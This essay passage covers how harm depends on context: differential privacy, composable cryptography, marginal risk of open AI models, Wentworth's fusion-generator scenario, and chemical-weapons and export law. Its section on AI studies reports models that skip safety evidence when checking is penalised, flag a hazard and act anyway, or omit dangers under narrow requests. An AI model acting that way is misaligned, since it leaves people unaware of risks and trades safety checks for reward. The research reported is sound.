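Anyone can read published statistics, just as anyone can read a published recipe. A health agency can't control what its readers already know, and a figure that reveals nothing personal to one reader may let another work out a neighbour's illness. Privacy researchers therefore had to deal with unknown contexts early on, and they worked out mathematically what they could still guarantee.

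### The aim that no useful release can meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set the aim that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) contains a proof, joint work with Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet a formal version of this aim.

Dwork's example is the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose Gross considers her exact height private, and an attacker knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little until an agency publishes women's average heights by nationality. If the Lithuanian average is 5 feet 6 inches (an invented figure), the attacker now knows that Gross is 5 feet 4 inches tall, even if her height was never in the database. Other readers learn nothing about her from the same table,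 so, as with the sedatives, no single judgment about whether it is safe is right for everyone.

The example seems to depend on an odd piece of knowledge, but the proof shows how to construct one for any useful release. A simplified version goes as follows:

1. Let y be 1 if a certain person has a disease and 0 if not.
2. Let w be 1 if an unpublished study found that a treatment works and 0 if not. Both results are equally likely in advance, whatever y is.
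3. An informant who knows y and w tells the attacker only whether they are equal.
4. This hint is worthless by itself, because y and w are as likely to match for a sick person as for a healthy one.
5. When the study comes out, the attacker reads w and works out y.

If the hint was "different" and the study found that the treatment works, then w is 1 and y is 0, so the person doesn't have the disease.

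In a real release, readers can partly predict many of the findings, and the publisher may have blurred the figures. The full proof handles both problems by extracting an unpredictable string from the findings and using it to hide the secret. The attack still works on blurred figures if readers can learn roughly the right answers. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They concede that their attacker is arguably contrived, since the hint has to come from someone who knows the data.

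However, attackers have done something similar with ordinary public records. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe how someone identified the Massachusetts governor's medical records by matching anonymised hospital data with the voter register.

Encryption can meet an aim much like Dalenius's because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A public database has no such key, since its legitimate users and its attackers see the same answers.

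### Differential privacy

Dwork's response was to promise less. Under *differential privacy*, a bad disclosure can still happen, but it will be almost as likely whether or not a given person's data are in the database. A randomised procedure K has this property at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs:

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

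A smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most about 1.105.

Randomised response, a much older survey technique, has this property. *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) gives the procedure for a sensitive yes-or-no question. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They therefore give the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The probability of a "yes" is 3/4 if the true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

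The survey can still show how common the trait is. If a share p of the population has the trait, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 350 of 1,000 people say "yes", the researcher can estimate that p is about 0.20, without knowing which of the 350 have the trait.

What an attacker already knows doesn't weaken the bound. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

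odds after the answer = odds before × Pr(answer if the truth is yes) / Pr(answer if the truth is no)

The odds before the answer include everything the attacker has learned elsewhere. The last ratio depends only on the coins and is at most 3. If the respondent answers again with fresh coins, the product of the two ratios is at most 9, and ε doubles to about 2.20.

| Attacker's belief that the truth is yes | After one "yes" | After two "yes" answers |
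|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |

The attacker may end up nearly certain, but mostly because of what they knew at the start. (The coins must be private, since an attacker who saw them land would know which answers were true.)

For a count, the publisher can add random noise instead. One person changes a count by at most 1, whatever else the database contains, so noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.1, the published number is typically off by about 10, which hardly matters for a count of 100,000 but makes a count of 12 almost useless.

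The protection also weakens with each further answer a person gives. Ten randomised answers give a ratio of up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The bound on each answer holds in every context, but the combined bound depends on how many answers the person has given.

### What the bound leaves out

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) gives the example of a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer is evidence about Ada's health as well as his own. If the two always had the same disease status, two "yes" answers would multiply the odds that Ada has the disease by 9, even though she answered only once.

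Researchers have disagreed about whether differential privacy therefore assumes that people's data are unrelated. Tschantz and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because it limits the effect of changing Ada's answer, and that effect depends only on the procedure. How much an attacker learns about Ada's health also depends on how families share genes. In the terms used for artifacts, the effect of changing her answer is an artifact-only property, but how much an attacker learns about her health is not.

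This distinction also explains why the approach is compatible with a "no free lunch" theorem by Kifer and Machanavajjhala. As presented in lecture slides from Duke University (2012), the theorem rules out guaranteeing both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about the data and the attacker. It concerns what an attacker can learn about a person, which differential privacy does not limit by itself. In *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), Kasiviswanathan and Smith instead compare what an attacker concludes from the real release with what the same attacker would have concluded if one person's data had been left out. They prove that for small ε the two conclusions are close, whatever the attacker believed beforehand.

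But a person can be harmed by conclusions that don't depend on their data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith imagine a health insurer that learns from a study that smoking is linked to lung disease and raises every smoker's premium. Even a smoker who took no part in the study pays more. Dwork and Roth accept that the study may have harmed the smoker, though it might also persuade the smoker to quit. They say it did not leak the smoker's information.

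The same issue arose when the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 US census. Critics showed that they could predict the ethnicity of North Carolina voters from surnames and addresses about as accurately with the protected data as with the 2010 data. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that such predictions use patterns in the population, and that calling them a privacy breach would "define science to be a privacy attack".

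That is a reasonable way to define privacy, but it doesn't help a tenant whom a landlord rejects after guessing their ethnicity. The bound was not meant to cover facts about large groups. For a group of c people, exp(ε) becomes exp(cε), so even with ε = 0.01, the limit for 1,000 smokers is a factor of about 22,000.

Buyers can easily mistake the bound for a stronger promise. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor that guarantees no one in a database can be re-identified. NIST has published guidelines to help organisations evaluate such claims. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes several ways to translate ε into a limit on what an attacker comes to believe. The methods rest on different assumptions, and the paper finds that none is best for every application.

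### Protocols that stay secure in any system

Cryptographers have a second guarantee of this kind. A cryptographic protocol, which is a set of rules for exchanging messages securely, can be secure alone but fail when people use it alongside others.

Suppose Alice submits a bid in an online auction as a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the bid until she opens it, and she can't change it. But Bob can copy the sealed message and submit it as his own. When Alice opens hers, he copies that step too and ties with her. With some kinds of commitment, he can alter his copy so that it contains her bid plus one dollar. The commitment worked as designed, but the auction also needed the bids to be independent.

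Ran Canetti published a general remedy in *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (2000). It compares the protocol with an ideal service, such as a perfectly trustworthy person who collects the bids and reveals them at the end. For every attacker A on the real protocol, there must be an attacker S on the ideal service such that, for every surrounding system Z:

what Z observes with the protocol and A ≈ what Z observes with the ideal service and S

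Z includes the users and every other program they run. If no Z can tell the two cases apart, the protocol adds no danger beyond what the ideal service would have allowed. A protocol that allows Bob's trick fails this test, because the trusted person would never give him a sealed bid to copy. Canetti (2001) states in *Universally composable security* that the guarantee holds even when the protocol is part of an arbitrary system. He considered this essential for a setting as unpredictable as the internet.

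Some tasks can't meet this standard without outside help. In 2001 Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two people cannot make universally composable commitments just by exchanging messages. Roughly, a security proof requires S to discover what a cheating sender has sealed, so that S can pass it to the trusted person. But if S could do this with only the powers of an ordinary participant, a dishonest receiver could also discover what an honest sender had sealed.

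The usual solution is a *trusted setup*, such as a random string that everyone uses and nobody has rigged. In the proof, S chooses the string together with a secret key that opens the envelopes, but in real use nobody should have that key. The setup brings back an assumption about the context, much like the assumption in a contract, because whoever generated the string could have kept the key and used it to read every bid.

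Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, removed the need for a trusted string by changing the definition of security. They gave S and the surrounding system more computing power than real participants are thought to have. However, their protocols rely on new assumptions about which calculations are hard.

### Limits on an artifact's own contribution

Both guarantees limit what the artifact adds to a situation. Neither promises that the situation is safe. For differential privacy, the promise about any bad outcome has this form:

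for every context c: Pr(bad outcome with the artifact in c) ≤ exp(ε) × Pr(bad outcome with the baseline in c)

The *baseline* is whatever the artifact is compared with. In Dwork's example, an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross. If her chance of rejection without her data in the database is 1%, then with ε = 0.1 her data can raise it to at most about 1.1%. If the chance without her data is 20%, the limit is about 22%, and she may well be rejected, though probably not because her data was included.

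The argument against a context-free verdict doesn't rule out this promise, because the same artifact can meet it both where harm occurs and where it doesn't. The promise can also be an artifact-only property if its baseline requires no facts about the world. For differential privacy, the baseline is the same procedure run without one person's record. For Canetti's protocols, it is an ideal service that the designer describes in full. In both cases, mathematicians can make the comparison with the baseline without knowing who will use the results.

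What counts as harm depends on the baseline. The study raised the smoker's premium compared with no study at all, but it did almost nothing to the smoker compared with the same study minus one participant. Dalenius's aim used no study as the baseline, which is why no useful database could meet it.

### Marginal risk

A similar comparison has become common in debates about open AI models, whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines *marginal risk* as the additional risk from these models relative to existing technology, closed models or another reference point. For instance, if a model only repeats biological information already on Wikipedia, its marginal risk is low even if the information is dangerous.

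They propose six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the additional risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed all the steps. They also applied the steps to two cases. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same ones. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable. Image-editing software could already produce these images, but open models made this much easier for people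 without special skills, and good defences were hard to find.

The steps require facts about attackers, defences and rival products, so marginal risk depends on more than the artifact. It is an estimate for one threat at one time, and a better spam filter could lower it without any change to the model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover threats nobody has thought of or weigh the risk against the benefits of releasing a model.

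The choice of baseline can also determine the result. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, repeats the advice to compare open models with closed models or with older technologies. A model might add a great deal to what people can do with a search engine but almost nothing to what they can do with a rival's model. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided, among other conditions, that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

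When each new model's risk is measured against the models already available, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that makes some attack 10% more likely than it was before. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they have made the attack 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as likely. Ten statistical releases with ε = 0.1 can add up similarly, to a factor of exp(1) ≈ 2.7. But an agency can keep a running total for its own database and stop at a limit, whereas no single organisation decides how many AI models are released.

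### Molecules, code and plans

Code suits this kind of limit best of the three kinds of artifact, because a program affects the world only through the computer that runs it. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program's secret inputs have no effect on its public outputs, a property called *noninterference*. Tschantz and colleagues point out that noninterference is the same as differential privacy with ε = 0. Such a program won't reveal a secret password through its public outputs to anyone, whatever they already know.

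Even this proof covers only the outputs that its model includes. In 2018 researchers announced the Spectre attacks, which recovered secrets by measuring small differences in a processor's timing. Proofs that had left out timing did not cover these attacks. A program can also do harm without revealing any password, as the guidance software did in Ariane 5.

For a molecule, the nearest equivalent would be a promise that a new sedative is no more harmful than an existing one in any context. An exact copy of the old drug would meet it, at least dose for dose, though a cheap copy might reach more people. For a drug with a new structure, the promise would require a full comparison of the two drugs' harms, which nobody can make. A limit on quantity can hold in every context, since a 50-milligram packet can't supply more than 50 milligrams. But the harm from that amount depends on who takes it, and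 one person can buy ten packets.

How much a molecule adds to someone's ability to cause harm also depends on who obtains it. The list of predicted poisons from the 2022 experiment would add little for a state that already knows how to make VX. It might add more for someone with a laboratory who wanted a poison that isn't on inspectors' lists. A limit that held for every user would have to cover the person who gained the most, and calculating it would require knowing what that person could already do.

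A plan can have a firm limit on the resources it uses directly. If a bank account for the pipe repair holds $500 and allows no overdraft, the crew can't spend more than that from it, whatever goes wrong. The harm to patients in the cold hospital ward is harder to limit, because it comes through a connection that isn't in the plan. The size of that harm also depends on the baseline. The repair makes the patients colder than they would be if the crew left the pipe alone for the afternoon, but it may keep them warmer than they would be if the pipe burst that night. The crew, the hospital and whoever pays for the repair could each prefer a different comparison, and the plan contains no reason to choose one over another.

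## Would it be enough to ask the AI about harmful uses?

If nobody can guarantee in advance that a design is harmless, the user could at least ask the AI how someone might do harm with it. In 2020 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a case in which asking would have revealed the danger, but nobody thought to ask.

### The fusion generator scenario

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth imagines asking "GPT-N", a far more capable successor to the language models of the time, for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works, he puts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. GPT-N would have told him so if he had asked, but he didn't think to. With so many people using the plans, somebody will eventually work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear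 weapon at home.

One of the two premises of Wentworth's argument is that sharing information is irreversible. Some researchers had hoped to make AI safer by limiting it to reversible actions, but Wentworth points out that such an AI couldn't share information, so it could do very little. This is a particular problem for an oracle, which only answers questions.

The other premise is that users don't know which questions to ask. People don't fully understand what they want and can't work out every consequence of a large change. Wentworth compares an AI used as a tool to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. Most adults can see how a saw might hurt them. But the main reason to use a powerful AI is to solve problems that are too complicated for people, and the dangers in those problems are the hardest to see.

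He concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions, so its designers have to ask them instead. Some table saws, for example, stop when the blade touches skin, whoever is using them. Designers can overlook things too, but they need to ask the right questions only once, whereas users need to ask them every time.

### Replies to Wentworth

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that nothing is inherently safe, because there may always be some danger that people have overlooked. A knife isn't safe either, and nobody would give one to a baby. Shah wanted a reason to think that this danger was likely or serious enough to deserve attention.

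Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. With enough landings, a confusing design makes such mistakes almost certain.

Shah found this clearer but still too strong. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and thought they could keep falling. Engineers already use software to find their mistakes, and they could use AI the same way. He expected AI to eventually do most of this work, but thought it reasonable to rely partly on people until then.

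The long-run risk of a catastrophic oversight depends heavily on the rate of learning. Suppose the chance of one is 1% this year. If it stays at 1%, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. If it halves every year, the chance of one ever happening is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%.

However, the accidents people have learned from have often been ones they could survive and study. Governments could take thalidomide off the market once doctors recognised the harm, but nobody could withdraw bomb plans that millions of people had downloaded. So Shah's reply is more convincing for ordinary accidents than for the kind Wentworth describes.

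Another participant proposed that the AI should check that the user both wants the result of a request and understands its consequences. In the fusion case, it would continue the conversation until the user clearly understood and approved of the effects on society. This would probably have stopped Wentworth's well-meaning inventor, but it would not stop someone who wanted a bomb, because that person would understand the consequences and approve of them. The proposal also requires the AI to have worked out the consequences itself.

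Another reply is that the scenario is a case of misuse in what Bostrom called a vulnerable world. On this view, GPT-N did what its user wanted, and the remedy is to control who can use it. Someone else in the discussion suggested letting only its designers use it. The response was that restricting access is necessary but not sufficient, because a small, well-meaning group could still request a generator, forget to ask about bombs and release the plans.

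One commenter doubted the example because a bomb-maker also needs materials and concealment, and the electricity required would attract attention. The same barriers limited the danger from the predicted poisons in the 2022 experiment. Wentworth's scenario removes most of these barriers by assuming that the generator is cheap and simple.

### Whether models mention dangers unasked

Wentworth assumed that the AI would not mention a danger unless someone asked. Tests show that this varies greatly among real models.

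In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave three older models, Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3, 300 questions from a programming forum, all of which contained insecure code. In one, a programmer wanted to remove stray characters from web addresses, but the code also switched off a check on websites' identity, which could let an attacker intercept the data. All three models explained how to remove the characters, but none mentioned the check. Detection rates for the insecure code ranged from 12.6% to 40%.

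Users often fail to make up for this. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues watched 14 professional developers write software with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first request, although they had just discussed it in an interview. Only two caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One did so by asking the assistant whether any concerns remained, and it named a kind of attack he hadn't thought of. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports that the assistant Copilot is more likely to give useful security advice when the request asks for it.

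A narrow request can also keep a model from reporting a danger it can recognise. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. Four models reported the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule.

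In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 still mentioned the second finding in 83% to 96% of cases when the request was narrow, while GPT-5 left it out of every complete answer. Shin suggests that developers may have given different weight to following instructions and reporting dangers, but the study didn't test this.

Shin also had a second model review the first one's work for critical omissions. The first model had missed the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, and the second caught it in every one. The second model raised false alerts in three of 24 cases that had no second danger. The sample is small, so even a reviewer that missed 12% of dangers would have about a 5% chance of catching all 24. But with a standing review of this kind, the question gets asked automatically, which is close to what Wentworth wanted from designers.

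Developers can also train models to volunteer warnings. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a test based on 104 established safety facts. In one example, a parent asks for a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. A good answer mentions the choking risk, whereas a bare refusal would leave the parent unaware of it.

A model can flag a danger and still go ahead. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless instructions for a robot in scenes that contained a hidden danger. One instruction, for example, was to move a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the danger before acting. With an oracle, a person could at least read the warning before anyone acted.

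In all these tests, the researchers already knew the danger, because otherwise they couldn't have scored the answers. The results don't show whether a model would notice a danger in a new design that no person had thought of, as GPT-N could.

### What each answer can establish

Suppose the user does ask. In terms of the harm relation H, the two possible answers for an artifact a are:

- "There is a harmful use": (a, c) ∈ H for at least one context c
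- "There is no harmful use": (a, c) ∉ H for every context c

The AI can prove that the generator has a harmful use by giving one example. If it describes a change that turns the generator into a bomb, physicists can check the calculations without building anything. No single example can prove that the generator has no harmful uses, because that claim covers every context, including those that don't exist yet.

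Some questions have easily checked evidence for either answer. One is whether a network can be drawn on a flat surface without its lines crossing, because mathematicians have proved that every network that can't be drawn this way contains a part that shows it can't. Nobody has a comparable theorem for checking that a design is harmless.

Engineers' methods for finding hazards don't fill this gap. *ARGOS* (2026) notes that automated versions usually start from a fixed list of a robot's functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", so they fail when users can give the robot any instruction.

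Almost every artifact has some harmful use, so it's more useful to ask about a specific kind and size of harm, such as whether the device could explode with more than a certain force. Physics can sometimes support answering "no", because a device can't release more energy than it contains or receives. But someone has to think to ask about explosions, and the answer wouldn't cover other harms, such as poisonous fumes.

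A "no" can still be useful evidence. Suppose 10% of designs have a serious harmful use, and the AI finds 90% of those uses and never raises a false alarm. If it finds none, the chance that one exists falls to:

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the AI finds only half of them, the chance is about 5.3%. Researchers can measure how often it finds known dangers, but it may do worse on unfamiliar ones. Asking again adds little if the AI overlooks the same danger each time.

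Asking would not be enough, because the AI also has to look for evidence of harmful uses. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, let four models inspect safety evidence before deciding whether to launch a system. In a set of 50 scenarios, all four always looked when there was no penalty or other consequence for doing so. When looking lost them 60 points, compared with a reward of 100 for a successful launch, they looked between 18% and 72% of the time.

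### Missing context and dangerous answers

An AI may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the context. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test in which researchers withheld half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Four leading models gave a confident answer without pointing out that information was missing in 6% to 28% of cases, according to an AI judge. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) lists limited knowledge of context among the main reasons models can be unsafe.

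The AI could ask for the missing facts, but users can describe only their own situation and plans. Wentworth's inventor could have answered every question honestly without knowing who would download the design.

A list of harmful uses can also be dangerous. If the inventor had asked GPT-N to prove that the generator could become a bomb, a complete answer would have been instructions for making one. A brief warning not to publish the plans would have been safer, but without the details, the inventor could not have checked whether it was justified.

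Refusing to answer doesn't fully solve this. If an AI declines to discuss harmful uses only when serious ones exist, users can infer from a refusal that there is something to find. Researchers call the danger of drawing people's attention to such things an attention hazard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges that its own findings carry this hazard, but justifies publishing them on the grounds that secrecy would make safeguards harder to develop. For a dangerous design, the AI's developer could send the details to a few trusted reviewers and give the user only their verdict. This would require rules about who may receive what information.

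### Monitoring real fusion reactors

Fusion researchers have considered a milder version of Wentworth's problem. A fusion power plant wouldn't normally contain material for nuclear weapons, but an operator could secretly use one to produce some. *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (Glaser, Goldston and Huber, 2025) studies whether a detector outside the reactor could reveal this.

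The detector would look for antineutrinos, particles that pass through any shielding. In simulations, a one-ton detector 25 metres away could clearly reveal the production of about 8 kilograms of plutonium in a month. Physics World's *Antineutrino detectors could spot signs* adds that inspectors wouldn't need access to the reactor buildings.

This is a safeguard on use. The same design could produce only electricity in one country and plutonium in another, and the detector would help inspectors tell which was happening. Here too, it is easier to show misuse than to rule it out. A strong signal would reveal plutonium production, but amounts too small to detect could add up over the years. On its own, the detector could rule out a total of 8 kilograms of plutonium for at most 237 days with one reactor design and 1,609 days with another.

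Experts disagree about how closely inspectors need to watch fusion plants. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (Hua, Desai and colleagues, 2022) argued that misuse would require major changes to a plant, and that export controls would suit fusion better than the inspections used for ordinary nuclear reactors. Hua and Desai worked for the fusion company Helion, which would have had to accept such inspections. *Panel on Nonproliferation and Safeguards Aspects of Fusion* (Glaser, 2025) recommended involving international inspectors early and choosing designs that make military use difficult and inspection easy. Designers would therefore still have to do part of the work of preventing misuse.

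Commercial fusion plants are some years away, which leaves time to plan for inspections. Wentworth's generator would leave much less time, because anyone could start building one as soon as the plans were online. Inspectors could put a one-ton detector beside each of a few large power plants, but not beside every garage where someone might build a generator.

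## How do law and access rules deal with danger that depends on use?

Governments can make it a crime to hold ordinary things for certain purposes, even though they can't inspect every garage. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, takes this approach to almost any chemical that can hurt people.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Article II of the treaty, which the OPCW publishes in full, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. For a chemical a in context c:

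a is a weapon in c if toxic(a) and not (permitted(c) and consistent(a, c))

Toxicity is the only one of these tests that concerns the chemical alone, and it excludes few chemicals, since even caffeine can kill. The other tests depend on context. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Police may therefore use tear gas to control a riot, but the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the same gas is a chemical weapon if an army uses it as a method of warfare.

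Inspectors cannot observe what someone intends to do with a substance, but the condition about types and quantities gives them something they can check. A clinic's vial of botulinum toxin contains a few billionths of a gram, so treating eyelid spasms would not plausibly explain why a clinic had a kilogram.

The Trench's 2018 blog post *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals by default and allows them only for listed purposes. The ban therefore already covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

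The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare. Inspectors then visit the sites that make or use those chemicals. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The trade rules in this table come from the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

| Schedule | Peaceful use considered in listing a chemical | Trade |
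|---|---|---|
| 1 (includes VX) | Little or none | Only between treaty members |
| 2 | Not made in large commercial quantities | Only between treaty members |
| 3 | May be made in large commercial quantities | Buyers in other countries must certify the end use and promise not to pass the chemical on |

The amount of peaceful use is one criterion for listing, so even the schedules reflect context, but only as it was when governments agreed on them.

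Chlorine shows why the treaty needs a definition based on purpose. It is in none of the schedules, although armies used it in the First World War and attackers have used it in recent years. The Trench puts world production and trade at more than 55 million tonnes a year, far too much for inspectors to follow. If the treaty defined chemical weapons only by its schedules, chlorine would be a lawful weapon. But the treaty also needs the schedules, because without them inspectors would have no list of sites to visit and would have to ask every owner of a toxic chemical what they meant to do with it.

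Governments can be slow to update the schedules. The Soviet Union developed the nerve agents known as Novichok during the Cold War, and someone used one in 2018 to try to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Treaty members did not agree to list these agents until November 2019. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that this was the first update in the annex's history. The change took effect on June 7, 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The poison used on Skripal was already a chemical weapon under Article II, but the routine controls on listed chemicals did not apply to it until that date.

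AI could make such gaps more common. In March 2026 the OPCW's working group on AI reported that thousands of potential relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current control parameters. The group added that planning software might find ways to make known agents from unlisted ingredients. These possibilities are theoretical, and a relative predicted by computer to be lethal may turn out to be harmless or impossible to store. But a state that made one as a weapon would immediately break the treaty, even though inspectors working from the schedules could easily miss it.

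The group suggests using the same software to find these blind spots first. Publishing each discovery in a schedule would close a gap for inspectors, but it would also show poisoners which molecules to consider.

Governments also disagree about how much weight to give the definition. The Trench reports that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the purpose test, and that this influences its position on chlorine.

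### Export controls

Governments also list goods that have both civilian and military uses, and exporters need a licence to send these goods abroad. But weapons programmes need ordinary pumps, valves and computers too, and listing all of those would mean requiring a licence for a large amount of ordinary trade.

The United States dealt with danger that depends on use through *catch-all controls*, which apply to unlisted goods because of their end use or end user. In the speech *"Catch All" Controls*, Nilsson (2000), a US Commerce Department official, dates the first of them to the early 1980s, when they covered nuclear uses. Around the time of the Gulf War, the US government discovered that Iraq had used low-level goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. President George H. W. Bush announced wider rules in December 1990 (Wisconsin Project, *Tug of war over high-tech exports*).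 By 2000, according to Nilsson, over 95% of US exports were not on the Commerce Department's list, so most trade would have escaped these controls without a catch-all.

A sale of industrial furnaces to Iraq in 1990 shows how officials can infer a purpose. Iraq said it wanted the furnaces to make artificial limbs for war victims. As with the kilogram of botulinum toxin, the quantity didn't fit the stated purpose. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* reports that the four furnaces together could have produced far more than the limbs required, and that US officials thought they would make an excellent production line for atomic bomb and missile parts. The White House stopped the shipment when the furnaces were already in crates.

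Section 744.4 of the US export regulations, set out in BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, is a catch-all rule now in force. It bars anyone from exporting any item covered by the regulations without a licence if they know, at the time of export, that it will be used to make chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. BIS, the bureau that administers the regulations, can also tell a company that a particular customer poses an unacceptable risk. The bureau must refuse a licence if the export would make a material contribution to such weapons.

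"Know" includes having reason to believe. The Commerce Department therefore publishes warning signs, and Nilsson gives the example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. Exporters had complained that they couldn't tell which customers worried the government, so officials began to notify them. Even so, a careful exporter can be deceived by a believable story and supply equipment to a weapons programme without breaking any rule.

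The European Union has a similar system. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* explains that unlisted goods need authorisation if they are intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The rules also cover software and technology, and sending a file electronically can count as an export. A company that emailed an oracle's design abroad might need a licence, depending on what the recipient meant to do with it.

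### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Export officials have to guess at a buyer's real purpose, whereas the EU's AI Act starts from a written statement of purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines an AI system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The *provider* is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses it at work.

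A provider could try to avoid responsibility by describing a system's intended purpose narrowly. The Act therefore says that providers of high-risk systems must consider the risks from *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as well as from the intended use. This misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

The strictest duties for permitted systems apply to uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk becomes its provider in law, with all the provider's duties. The original company then no longer counts as the provider of that system.

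If an office buys a general-purpose assistant to write letters and its personnel department starts using it to rank CVs, the office has to meet the duties of a company that sells recruitment software, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed. A lawyer quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* calls the EU provisions that impose these duties potentially a "massive time bomb", because a company might become a provider without realising it.

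The rule makes whoever knows the new context responsible, but that company may know little about how the software works. Amendments adopted in July 2026 therefore require the original provider to hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. However, the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The office that ignored such a statement would be fully responsible but have no right to the information it needed. This may deter companies from changing a system's purpose, but it doesn't help the job applicants if a company does so anyway.

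These duties don't apply yet. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the rules for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, will apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028.

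*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and AI agents can be hard to identify. A company that sells an assistant for almost any task has written down very little about the context in which the assistant will be used.

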